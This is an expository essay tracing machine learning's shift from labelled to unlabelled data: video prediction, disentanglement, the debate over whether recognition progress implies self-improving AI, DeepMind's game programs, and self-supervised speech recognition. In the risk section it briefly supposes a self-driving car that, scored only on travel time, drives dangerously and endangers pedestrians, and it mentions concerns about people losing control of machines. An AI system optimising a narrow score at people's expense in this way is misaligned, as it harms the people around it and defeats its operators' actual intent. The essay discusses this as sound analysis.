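Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, identified this averaging as a reason for the blur in predicted video. In the moving parts of their test clips, a network trained on squared error scored 27.6 decibels on a standard measure of closeness to the real next frame, lower than the 28.6 scored by repeating the last frame. They then used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell real continuations from predicted ones and the first learns to make predictions that the second mistakes for real. A blurred average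 of several possible futures is easy to spot as fake, so the predictor has to pick one. Together with a penalty for blurred edges, adversarial training raised the score to 31.5, close to the 31.6 scored by a baseline that used optical flow, the measured motion of the pixels.

This problem is less severe for text, because a model can give each possible next word its own probability instead of averaging "left" and "right". Researchers did the same for pictures by predicting the pixels one at a time, with a probability for each value. Graves and Ranzato (2018) list two drawbacks of this method in *Unsupervised Deep Learning Tutorial*. For video, it can require millions of predictions per second. The loss also depends far more on how neighbouring pixels relate to each other than on what the picture shows, so the problem of the lawn remains even when the blur is gone.

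### Many descriptions fit the same pictures

More ambitiously, some researchers hoped that unlabelled data would reveal the separate causes behind a picture, such as the object, its position and the lighting. Bengio and colleagues favoured this approach because it is hard to know in advance which of these causes will matter for a later task. A "disentangled" representation gives each cause its own number, so a change in the lighting changes only one number.

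Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that data alone cannot single out such a representation. A simple case shows why. Suppose pictures of a dog vary in only two ways, its size z₁ and the brightness of the scene z₂. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other numbers:

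u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These are also independent, with the same bell curves. Since z₁ and z₂ can be worked out from u₁ and u₂, a program could use either pair to generate the same pictures equally often. But making the dog bigger changes both u₁ and u₂. Someone who has only the pictures, however many, can't tell which pair is the "real" one. Mixing the two numbers in other proportions gives infinitely many more pairs. Locatello and colleagues show that scrambled versions like this exist for any two or more independent factors whose distribution is smooth enough to have a density, even if they don't follow bell curves.

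The theorem rules out a method that would separate the factors for every possible source of data. Locatello and colleagues note that a method might still do so for real photographs, which may have regularities that suitable assumptions can exploit. The theorem also covers only independent factors, though they expect a similar result for others. More importantly for recognition, a scrambled description loses no information, so a classifier could learn from a few labels to work out the dog's size from u₁ and u₂ together. The theorem therefore proves that separating the factors requires some assumption, and a label is one way for a person to supply it, but it doesn't prove that recognition needs labels.

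In practice the assumptions of the time were not good enough. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods with six settings, 50 random starting points and seven datasets. The setting and the starting point mattered more than the method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels, and no evidence that disentangled representations reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

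### When the labels come free

The main benchmarks also favoured supervised learning. The ImageNet competition scored programs on how well they reproduced human labels, and gave every team 1.2 million labels free. A method that needed only a hundredth of those labels would have got no credit for the years of checking it could save.

An exception was STL-10, a test designed for unsupervised learning, with 100,000 unlabelled pictures and only 500 labelled ones in each of ten categories. Paine and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled pictures at a time and found that unsupervised pre-training raised accuracy by 3.87 percentage points. When they also randomly varied the colours of the labelled pictures, the gain from pre-training fell to 1.69 points. The gains from unsupervised learning were modest even on this test, though different benchmarks would have made it look better.

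### Counting bits

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook and New York University, nevertheless argued that the field would have to return to unlabelled data, because labels contain so little information. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely categories takes log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. Hinton and colleagues had already made the general point in 2006: a training example constrains a classifier only by the bits needed to specify its label, but it constrains a model of the input by the bits needed to specify the whole input. Graves and Ranzato did the sum for ImageNet, with the pictures reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values of 8 bits:

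Labels: 1.28 million × 10 bits ≈ 13 megabits

Pixels: 1.28 million × 128 × 128 × 3 × 8 bits ≈ 500 gigabits

The pictures contain about 39,000 times as many bits as the labels. Hinton applied similar reasoning to the brain in a 2014 comment. People have about 10¹⁴ synapses and live for about 10⁹ seconds, so determining the strength of every synapse would take about 10⁵ constraints per second. He argued that only the senses provide data at that rate.

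In his slides for a January 2017 talk, *A Path to AI*, LeCun illustrated the argument with a cake. Reinforcement learning is the cherry, with a few bits of information for some samples. Supervised learning is the icing, with 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and unsupervised learning is the sponge, with millions. Dubhashi and Lappin made much the same observation about labels a month later, but LeCun drew a different lesson from it. He saw reliance on labels as the next research problem, and thought solving it would give machines common sense and the ability to plan.

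A count of bits measures the amount of data, not its usefulness. A million pictures of television static would contain just as many bits but teach a network nothing about dogs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so most of the 500 gigabits are repetition, and much of the rest is grass and camera noise. Graves and Ranzato, who present the count, warn that "not all bits are created equal". Knowing a picture's category saves a model at most about 10 of the picture's 393,000 bits, so a model could ignore categories and still predict the pixels almost as well. LeCun partly concedes the point in his slides, where he adds "But these are unreliable bits!" to the figure of millions of bits.

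Supervised learning also did better than the argument would suggest. In his 2007 review, Hinton recommended using labels "only for perturbing features, not for creating them". The winning network of 2012 used labels to create its features, even though it had 60 million parameters and the labels provided only about a fifth of a bit of information for each. Presumably much of the remaining constraint came from the network's design and from techniques such as dropout, which this count leaves out. Hinton's calculation for the brain has the same weakness, since it assumes that every synapse needs its own piece of data.

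A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these objections. If only one pixel bit in 10,000 were useful for recognition, the ImageNet pictures would still hold 50 megabits of useful information, about four times as much as their labels, and unlabelled pictures are almost free. But the count doesn't show which bits are useful or how to make a network learn them. LeCun had written in the abstract of *Predictive Learning*, a 2016 talk for the NeurIPS conference, that the main technical difficulty was that the world is only partly predictable. In January 2017 he preferred adversarial training as a remedy, but conceded that for video it was still "far from a complete solution".

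## 2013 to 2019: The argument that recognition does not lead to autonomous machines

In February 2017 Dubhashi and Lappin cited supervised learning's reliance on labels to answer people who feared that AI might threaten humanity. Some of those people expected a "singularity", in which machines would learn to correct their own defects and produce ever better successors until they far surpassed humans at almost everything. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested this possibility in 1965. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought it inevitable, because computing power was growing exponentially.

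### Four premises and a conclusion

Dubhashi and Lappin did not number their steps, but their reasoning comes to this:

1. Almost all the recent advances in deep learning came from supervised training on large amounts of data.
2. Most data has no labels, and learning from unlabelled data is still a major unsolved problem.
3. The advances were in narrow tasks such as recognising images, not in general learning, which takes complex reasoning.
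4. None of these programs improves itself in the kind of loop Good imagined, and progress in AI comes in irregular bursts.
5. Therefore the jump from such learning to superintelligence is "more than fanciful".

Dubhashi and Lappin wrote that "almost all" of the advances were confined to labelled data, which allowed for exceptions. They mentioned two, programs from the London company DeepMind that had learned to play Atari video games and Go. They thought this line of research was still primitive for more complex tasks.

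Their conclusion is also narrower than the argument from labels, because it concerns superintelligence that improves itself, not autonomous machines in general. In the same article, they warned that AI was already automating jobs and cited estimates that up to half of all jobs in countries such as Sweden and the United States could disappear within a few decades. A program that did an accountant's work unsupervised would be consistent with that forecast.

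The argument works against Kurzweil. If recognition improved because people labelled millions of examples and made a few discoveries that nobody could schedule, then faster chips alone don't guarantee further improvement. But Dubhashi and Lappin went further and called the probability of a singularity "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future". They also wrote that AI was too immature for a credible assessment of its risks. These views are hard to reconcile, because calling a risk tiny requires assessing it.

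They added that most leading researchers agreed with them. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, replied that this misrepresents what researchers think and is irrelevant anyway, because a vote can't settle a scientific fact. The second reply seems to dismiss expert opinion too quickly. Nobody can look up or prove when a technology will arrive, and the opinion of people who build it is at least some evidence, although few of them foresaw the success of deep learning.

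### What other critics thought was missing

Several other researchers accepted most of these premises around the same time. They disagreed about what recognition lacked, and few drew the same conclusion.

In his January 2017 talk, LeCun called supervised learning insufficient for "real" AI because it doesn't provide common sense, which he described as the ability to fill in blanks. For example, in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large," a reader knows that "it" is the trophy, and that if the last word were "small" it would be the suitcase, because the reader knows how objects fit into containers. LeCun thought machines would have to learn this kind of knowledge the way animals mostly do, by watching the world and predicting it.

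LeCun also sketched an agent that would use this knowledge. One part estimates the present state of the world, another proposes actions, a simulator predicts the result of each action, and a critic predicts a score for how bad that result would be. The agent takes the action with the lowest predicted score. Part of the score would be a fixed safeguard, and the rest would come from training on people's values. His plan for building autonomous machines thus started from the weakness of supervised learning.

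In 2017 a group of cognitive scientists objected to the number of examples that recognition systems needed. A person can learn a new handwritten character from one example, and can then draw it, divide it into strokes and invent others in the same style. The standard dataset of handwritten digits has about 6,000 training examples of each digit. The scientists thought people learn so quickly because they build causal models, which represent what causes what and let them work out what would happen if something changed. Their objection doesn't depend on labels, because a program that needed a billion unlabelled pictures would be just as far from learning as people do.

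Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, similarly distinguished AI that represents knowledge about the world and reasons with it from AI that fits a function to examples, as students fit a curve to laboratory measurements. Darwiche concluded from deep learning that some tasks that had seemed to need reasoning needed only a well-fitted function. To show what a function lacks, he borrowed an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A driver with a list of left and right turns does as well as a driver with a map until a road is closed and the driver needs the map to find another route.

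Darwiche also thought that the field had quietly lowered its standards. Early researchers judged a translation program by how far it fell short of perfection, while people reading a foreign web page are grateful for anything better than no translation. He considered "human-level" a strange name for abilities that many animals have, since eagles saw better than any machine of the time and dogs respond to speech. But he did not conclude that autonomous machines were far off. He warned that even limited AI could tempt people to build autonomous systems with all kinds of risks, and suggested that the public debate focus on "automation" rather than "AI".

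In *Deep Learning* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus gave a longer list of deep learning's faults. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) counts ten, including a need for large amounts of data, limited transfer from one task to another and a failure to use what people already know. According to *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus recommended unsupervised learning as one remedy, along with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules as in algebra or logic, and hybrids of rules and networks. Learning without labels would therefore have addressed only some of his objections.

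Marcus also pointed out that Hinton had told a reporter he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation because of its dependence on labelled data. But that dependence comes from the choice of training target, since backpropagation works the same way whether the target is a label typed by a person or a hidden part of the image.

Researchers who build robots modelled on infants were concerned that deep learning required an engineer to write a new objective for each new task, while children decide for themselves what to practise. Some of them let a robot reward itself for learning progress, meaning the rate at which its predictions improve. Suppose the robot watches a rolling ball and some leaves in the wind, and its prediction error starts at 0.8 for both. An hour later the error is 0.3 for the ball and still 0.8 for the leaves. The robot gets a reward of 0.5 for the ball and none for the leaves,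 so it keeps watching the ball until its predictions stop improving, then looks for something else. A robot that sought only surprise would keep watching the leaves. Robots have used methods of this kind to learn to move in any direction on slippery surfaces and to handle soft objects.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) warned mainly against inferring general competence from a single performance. When a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that the person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby can play. Brooks observed that a program that gives the same caption has none of this knowledge. He added that each new use of machine learning took a great deal of human preparation, including input code, a training set and a design made for that use. Models trained on pictures and text together now answer such questions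 easily, but the warning still applies to any system that has shown only one skill.

### What the conclusion needs

These criticisms explain why success at recognition was weak evidence that autonomous machines were near, but they do not make it evidence that such machines were far away. Suppose that in 2010 someone put the chance of self-improving machines by 2040 at 10 per cent, and then learned how well recognition had gone. If that success was equally likely whether or not such machines were coming, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. If it was 1.5 times as likely in a world where they were coming, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, and the estimate rises to about 14 per cent. Premises 1 to 3 are good reasons to keep the ratio of the two likelihoods close to 1, but not to lower the estimate below 10 per cent.

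Premise 4 is also a little evidence that self-improving machines were not close in 2017. If they had been only five years away, laboratories would probably have had crude versions already. The absence of crude versions is weaker evidence against more distant dates.

To reach "exceedingly small", the argument needs the further premise that learning without labels, general reasoning, or self-improvement will take a very long time to achieve. Dubhashi and Lappin called the first two a major open challenge, but an open challenge could take two years to solve or fifty. They also remarked that progress comes in unanticipated bursts, which makes it harder to predict a long wait with confidence.

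Martin Smith, a reader in Virginia, made roughly this point in a letter to the journal headed *Address the Consequences of AI in Advance*. Smith accepted the criticism of exponential growth but thought that computer science might be "just one conceptual breakthrough away" from general intelligence, which existing computers, sensors and algorithms would then quickly make practical. Smith argued that it was not too early to study the consequences, because nobody could know whether the breakthrough would come tomorrow or in ten years. The letter gave no reason to think that one breakthrough would be enough, rather than several. But a reasonable chance that general intelligence will arrive soon is enough to justify studying its consequences.

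Deep learning was a burst of this kind, and the critics drew opposite lessons from it. Brooks stressed that it had taken thirty years and was an isolated event, and that no law predicts when the next will come. Darwiche passed on a colleague's comment that such a surprising success should remind researchers that advances can arrive suddenly. Both are right about the history, so it gives little help in predicting when the next advance will come.

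Another exchange of letters in the same journal concerned labelled data. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher in Edinburgh, had argued in the same issue as Dubhashi and Lappin that smart machines were no threat to humanity. Myriam Abramson replied that adversarial training would reduce the reliance on labelled data and the people who produce it, and would lead toward software that can improve itself. Bundy answered that it is all too easy to extrapolate from a spectacular success in a narrow area to success everywhere else.

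Abramson was right that the need for labels would shrink, though this happened mostly because of other methods. The second half of the prediction depends on the assumption that the need for labels was what kept recognition systems from improving themselves. Dubhashi and Lappin's first two premises matter to their conclusion only if something similar is true. If labels have little to do with self-improvement, then neither their abundance nor their disappearance would indicate how close self-improvement is.

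Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz had expressed similar doubts about superintelligence in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, more than a year before Dubhashi and Lappin's article. They saw "surprisingly little progress" toward general intelligence, and thought that a runaway chain of self-improvement conflicted with what is known about the limits of computation. But they still urged computer scientists to investigate how people might lose control of machines, even if the risk was very small and far off. They also warned that an autonomous system in charge of weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biological molecules "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

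### Learning Atari games from the score

The best evidence at the time that machines could learn to act without labels came from games. DeepMind's Atari program used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how good each action is in each situation. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu, Silver and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the version for Atari. The value Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the program can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. After each step the program corrects its estimate:

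Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, γ is the discount factor and α is a small step size. For example, the program for the motorised camera in Rex's garden values turning left at 2.0. The camera turns left, the dog comes into the frame, and the reward is 1. The best action from the new position has a value of 3.0. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate for the move is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, which is 1.7 more than the old one. With α = 0.1, the program raises its stored value to 2.17. Over many repetitions, these corrections make the values of earlier actions reflect the rewards they led to.

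For a small problem, the program can keep these values in a table. An Atari game has too many possible screens for that, so Mnih and colleagues trained a convolutional network to take the screen as input and output a value for every possible action. Training reduces the square of the term in brackets. This is nearly supervised learning, except that the target comes from the game score and the program's own estimates rather than from a person.

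Successive screens look almost alike, which makes them poor training data when used in order. The program therefore stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them, a method called experience replay. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that performance fell severely without it. They scored each game on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional games tester is 100. The program scored above 75 in more than half of 49 games and beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall.

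The same design and settings worked for all 49 games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, so a network that had mastered Breakout could not play Boxing. Although the method was fairly general, every program it produced was narrow, which is consistent with premise 3.

The network also learned slowly. In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving ice floes to collect the pieces of an igloo. The network practised for 924 hours of game time, compared with about two hours for the professional, but reached less than 10 per cent of the professional's level. A later version did better than the professional after 924 hours, but had reached only 8 per cent of the professional's level after 100 hours. Two of the cognitive scientists who had criticised deep learning watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice.

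### Go with human games and without

Go was a harder test because the number of possible positions is enormous and a move's value may become clear only a hundred moves later. DeepMind's first champion, AlphaGo, began with imitation learning. A network learned from about 30 million positions in human games to predict the player's move. The network then improved by playing against versions of itself. During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks with a search through possible continuations.

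Darwiche used AlphaGo's design to answer people who told him that no animal can play Go. He pointed out that AlphaGo combined neural networks with search and other techniques, some of them fifty years old, so it was not simply a function fitted to examples. This defends his claim about neural networks, but it weakens any argument that machines are limited because recognition is limited. If adding search makes a recogniser far more capable, we can infer little about what the whole system can do from what the recogniser can do alone.

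AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games. It knew the rules and began with random moves. For each position its network gives a probability pₐ to every move a and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then tries out continuations, starting with those the network prefers, and arrives at its own probabilities πₐ. When the game ends, the actual result z is known. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the loss is

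(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ ln pₐ

The first part of the loss trains the network to predict who will win. The second part is cross-entropy, the same loss used in object recognition, but with the search's move probabilities in place of a label entered by a person. Because the search looks several moves ahead, the moves it selects are usually better than the network's first guess. The network learns to choose those moves immediately, so the next search starts from a better network, and the cycle repeats.

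DeepMind then applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The resulting program, AlphaZero, mastered three games by playing against itself. *First AlphaGo; Now AlphaZero* (Laursen, 2018) contrasts this self-play with the human guidance that had gone into AlphaGo.

| Program | Human games used | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari network (2015) | None | 924 hours per game | Over 75% of professional level in more than half of 49 games |
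| AlphaGo (2016) | About 30 million positions | Imitation, then self-play | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | 4.9 million games in three days | Beat the AlphaGo that had played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | None | 44 million games of chess in four hours | Beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses |

These results are consistent with the first premise, since "almost all" allows for exceptions. They are stronger evidence against the idea that labels are necessary, because removing the human examples in Go produced a stronger player. The fourth premise also holds, but only on a strict reading, in which Good's loop requires a machine that gets better at building machines. AlphaGo Zero improved its own play in a loop, going from random to superhuman within days, but it did not improve its learning method, search or network architecture,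 all of which people had designed.

### Rules, scores and unlimited practice

Sceptics answered that games are unusually easy places to learn. One reason, mentioned in The India Forum (2021), is that board games have precise rules that a programmer can encode. A program can use these rules to compute the exact position that will follow any move, so it can look ahead without acting. LeCun wanted agents to learn this kind of simulator by observation, but in Go the programmers wrote it themselves. The Atari network had no such rules and did not learn to predict the screen, an approach known as model-free learning. LeCun judged that this approach worked in games but not really in the real world.

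Games like Go also have a clear score, because the rules determine who won. Outside games, the score often leaves out something important. Dietterich and Horvitz imagined a passenger who asks a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. A program scored only on travel time might drive at 125 miles an hour and endanger pedestrians, because the passenger had not thought to mention their safety.

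A robot also cannot practice as fast as a chess program. Crowder (2018), in *Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch*, reports that a program played 44 million games in four hours, or about 3,000 games a second. A robot that made one attempt a minute, day and night, would need 84 years to make as many attempts. It would also wear out, and some of its early mistakes would break things, whereas a chess program can lose a game and start another without damage.

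Brooks added that the programs depended on the details of the game. A good human player can adapt to a small change in the rules, but AlphaGo couldn't. The cognitive scientists suggested similar changes to Frostbite, in which the player tries to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. People understand the new goal at once, but the Atari network would have needed retraining because the value it gave every action was based on the original score.

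This answer is convincing about robots, and it explains why a machine could beat the world's best Go players when no robot could be trusted to tidy a kitchen. But it also implies that a machine can learn to act well without labels wherever the rules are exact, the score is clear and practice is easy to repeat. Some useful work comes close to meeting these conditions. For example, a programmer can often write automatic tests for a piece of software, and a machine can then make any number of attempts to pass them. How widely the method applies depends on how much other work people can put into the same form, which the results in games could not show.

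### Three expectations

Neither author has changed position since. In 2021 Dubhashi acknowledged how quickly AlphaZero had overtaken a forecast by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had guessed that getting AlphaGo to play even chess well would take significant human effort. But Dubhashi still considered it pure speculation to claim that AI was a more imminent threat to humanity than climate change.

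Lappin returned to the subject in a book that, according to Queen Mary University of London's *New Book* (2025), still separates imagined dangers from real ones. The publisher's announcement, *Urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats, scientist reveals*, says he sets aside fears of superintelligent machines because they are not rooted in the engineering of current systems. He is more worried about lost jobs, disinformation and the power of large companies, which produced 32 major machine-learning models in 2022 while universities produced three. Marcus has also kept to his earlier view. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he thinks large language models, which learn by predicting text, will probably never bring the revolution their developers promised, though some other kind of general AI could.

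The engineering of current systems is no longer what it was in 2017, so the original argument needs checking against what happened next. Dubhashi and Lappin made no dated forecasts, but three expectations follow from their premises, or from the broader argument from labels, if one assumes that the obstacles would last:

1. **Recognition stays tied to labels.** The best systems for speech and objects should go on needing large sets of examples that people have labelled. A system that learned mostly from unlabelled recordings or pictures and did equally well would count against this, even if it needed a few labels at the end.
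2. **Skill stays narrow.** Each new task should require new data and new engineering, as each Atari game required a new network. A single trained model that could do many tasks its developers had not prepared it for would be a counterexample.
3. **Independent action must wait for independent learning.** A machine should be unable to carry out long and varied tasks alone until it can also acquire knowledge without people choosing the data, the targets and the schedule.

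Dubhashi and Lappin did not assert the third expectation, but without it the argument from labels does not apply to machines that act alone without improving themselves. The expectation was already doubtful in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. That version of AlphaGo had first learned from human moves, and its developers had stopped training it before the match. During the match it chose every move without their help and did not learn from the game it lost.

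## 2018 to 2026: Learning speech with few or no transcripts

The first expectation, that the best recognisers would go on needing large sets of labelled examples, began to prove wrong for English speech in 2020. That year, a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of untranscribed audiobooks and just ten minutes of transcribed speech made fewer errors on a standard test than Deep Speech 2, Baidu's 2015 system, which had trained on 11,940 transcribed hours. A year later, a related method used no transcribed recordings. Transcripts were still useful, though, and some developers collected enormous numbers of them from the web to train recognisers that worked on many more kinds of recording. For most of the world's languages, accuracy still depends heavily on how much transcribed speech exists.

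### Picking the hidden sound from a line-up

From 2018, several groups trained programs to learn from raw speech by prediction. *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), from Facebook, describes the version that later systems built on. Given the 1.2-second recording of "Leave it, Rex", a convolutional network turns the sound wave into a list of about 60 vectors, one every 20 milliseconds. The program then hides some stretches of this list, such as the vectors for the vowel in "leave". A Transformer, a network in which every position can draw on all the others, uses the surrounding sound to compute a description of what belongs in each gap.

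The model only has to pick the missing sound out of a set of candidate sound units, not rebuild it. Another part of the model makes these units by replacing each original vector with one entry from each of two lists of 320, which allows 102,400 combinations. Training adjusts the entries along with the rest of the model, so nobody decides what they stand for. For each gap, the candidates are the true unit and 100 distractors from other hidden places in the same recording. They usually share a speaker, room and microphone, so the model has to rely mostly on differences between the speech sounds.

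The contrastive loss measures how well it does:

L = −ln [ exp(s(c, q)/κ) / Σ exp(s(c, q̃)/κ) ]

Here c is the description computed for the gap, q is the true unit, and the sum runs over every candidate q̃, including the true one. The similarity s is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The temperature κ sets how much differences in similarity count. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the similarities are 0.9 for the true unit and 0.1 and 0.2 for the only two distractors. The exponentials are e^1.8 = 6.05, e^0.2 = 1.22 and e^0.4 = 1.49, which add up to 8.76. The model gives the true unit a probability of 6.05/8.76, or about 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37.

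This is the same softmax and cross-entropy used in object recognition, with a piece of the recording in place of the category. With all 101 candidates, giving each the same probability would produce a loss of ln 101, about 4.6. At the real system's temperature of 0.1, the similarities in the example would give the true unit a probability of 0.999. Training at a low temperature therefore concentrates on distractors that are nearly as similar as the true unit.

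Training a model to choose between candidates also avoids two problems that had held back learning from video. It doesn't push the model to produce a blurred average of the candidates, and it doesn't require the model to reproduce every detail of the background.

### Ten minutes of transcripts

After this stage the model has useful descriptions of sounds but no letters. Developers add an output layer with a score for each letter and fine-tune the model on transcribed speech, using the CTC loss from Deep Speech 2. The best-known experiment pre-trained on 53,200 hours of audiobooks and tested on LibriSpeech, a standard collection that also consists of audiobooks. LibriSpeech has a clean test set and a harder one. The word error rates were:

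| Transcribed speech | Separate language model | Clean test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | No | 40.2% | 38.7% |
| 10 minutes | Yes | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| 960 hours | Yes | 1.8% | 3.3% |

Deep Speech 2 had error rates of 5.3 and 13.3 per cent on the same tests. Training with the full set of transcripts, rather than ten minutes of transcribed speech, removed about 60 per cent of the remaining errors, so labels were still useful, though much less necessary than before.

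The first row shows how much the ten-minute result depended on text. Without a language model, the recogniser got two words in five wrong. Ten minutes of speech contains perhaps 1,500 words, far too few to learn English spelling from. The language model supplied the missing knowledge, which it had learned from a large body of text people had written for other reasons. Nobody had to match that text to recordings, which is the expensive part of making a transcript.

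The test conditions were also favourable. People read audiobooks aloud clearly and in quiet rooms, and nearly all the pre-training audio was of the same kind as the test audio. We therefore can't infer from these results how well the model would perform on a phone call.

### Matching sounds to unrelated text

*Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) eliminated the remaining ten minutes of transcribed speech from training. Its method, wav2vec-U, is a bit like breaking a substitution cipher. Given a long enough message, a codebreaker can work out which symbol stands for which letter by knowing which letter patterns are common in the language.

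The program sorts the vectors from wav2vec 2.0 into 128 clusters and starts a new segment of sound wherever the cluster changes. A small network, the generator, then assigns a phoneme (a basic speech sound) or silence to each segment. Separately, a software tool converts ordinary text into phonemes, so "cat" becomes K, AE, T. The review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022) explains that such methods need units of speech and text that are close to each other, and phonemes are closer to sound than letters are.

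Training is adversarial, as it was for the video predictors of 2015. The second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability C that a phoneme sequence came from real text. Leaving out some penalty terms, the two networks compete over

V = E[ln C(text)] + E[ln(1 − C(generated))]

If the discriminator gives real text a probability of 0.9 and generated sequences 0.2, V is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8, or about −0.33. If it gives both 0.5, V is about −1.39. Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it. If the generator labels a common opening sound as the "ng" in "sing", the discriminator can learn to give those sequences a low probability, because English words don't begin with that sound. The generator then has to try another phoneme. In principle, a generator could also get a high probability from the discriminator by producing fluent sentences unrelated to the recording.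 But this one has only about 90,000 parameters and processes four segments at a time, so it can do little more than relabel the segments.

On the harder LibriSpeech test, this matching alone gave a word error rate of 18.0 per cent. Baevski and colleagues then used self-training, which trains another model on the first model's transcripts, called pseudo-labels. This cut the error rate to 6.5 per cent, and a better language model cut it to 5.9. A leading supervised system from 2019 had reached 5.8 per cent with 960 hours of transcripts, although the best systems of 2020 were below 4.

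The matching step worked about as well with only 9.6 hours of audio and 3,000 sentences of text. But it depended on a wav2vec 2.0 model that had already trained on 53,200 hours of audio, and on a tool for converting text to phonemes. For English, that tool looks words up in a pronunciation dictionary, and many languages have no such tool. Baevski and colleagues also took their vectors from the fifteenth of the wav2vec 2.0 network's 24 blocks because recognisers trained on transcripts had worked best with that block. So the method still relied on a lot of human preparation, even though its training used no transcribed speech.

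It was also fragile: when Baevski and colleagues left out the clustering, none of their training runs succeeded. *Towards End-to-end Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (2022) describes a second version that drops this kind of audio preparation and adds a self-supervised training target. Results in other languages were weaker than in English. Across six European languages, the first version had an average word error rate of 18.6 per cent, compared with 10.0 for supervised systems. In Swahili its error rate was 32.2 per cent, close to the 27.4 per cent of a supervised system from 2015.

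### Whisper and transcripts from the web

OpenAI's researchers instead used far more transcripts. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) argued that pre-training teaches wav2vec 2.0 and similar models to represent sounds but not to transcribe them, so researchers have to fine-tune the models, often on a single dataset. The fine-tuned model may then learn quirks of that dataset that don't hold elsewhere.

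The Whisper model learned from 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the web, with no self-supervised stage beforehand. About 117,000 of those hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired non-English speech with English translations. Whisper takes 30 seconds of sound at a time and predicts the text piece by piece.

Most of the preparation went into removing bad transcripts. Many were the output of older recognisers, and could often be identified because they used only capitals or had no commas. A program discarded these, along with transcripts in a different language from the recording. After training a first model, the researchers checked by hand large sources on which it had a high error rate, and found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio.

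Some faults remained in the training data. Early versions of Whisper made up plausible names for speakers because many web transcripts say who is talking. A short final round of training on transcripts without speakers' names stopped this. Most of the 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh speech with English translations were also English speech with English captions.

Radford and colleagues tested robustness by comparing Whisper with a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. They had not trained Whisper on the training set of any of the test collections.

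| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Switchboard (telephone) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Average of 13 sets other than LibriSpeech clean | 29.3% | 12.8% |

The two models were equally good on clean audiobooks, but Whisper made less than half as many errors on other recordings. Radford and colleagues think machines could beat people on a test and then do badly in practice because the machines had trained on thousands of examples from the test's dataset, while the people had not prepared for it. On 25 varied recordings, Whisper's error rate was only a fraction of a percentage point higher than that of professional transcribers who worked without computer help.

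The wav2vec 2.0 model was trained on audiobooks and used no language model, whereas Whisper was trained on a wide variety of recordings from the web, so the comparison can't show whether weak supervision itself makes models more robust than self-supervision does. The variety of Whisper's training data seems a better explanation. When Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized models on 4 per cent of their data, about 27,000 hours, the average error rate in English was 12.3 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for the full set. Most of the benefit of scale therefore seems to come early, at least for English. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, credits both the scale and the diversity of the data.

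A later experiment at Meta, formerly Facebook, supports this. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with self-supervised pre-training on different mixtures of transcribed speech and tested them on FLEURS, a multilingual collection. A model fine-tuned on a single source, which covered all the test languages but had little acoustic variety, got 35.7 per cent of characters wrong. Adding several other sources, but no recordings from FLEURS, reduced this to 21.0 per cent, and adding FLEURS recordings as well reduced it to 12.0 per cent.

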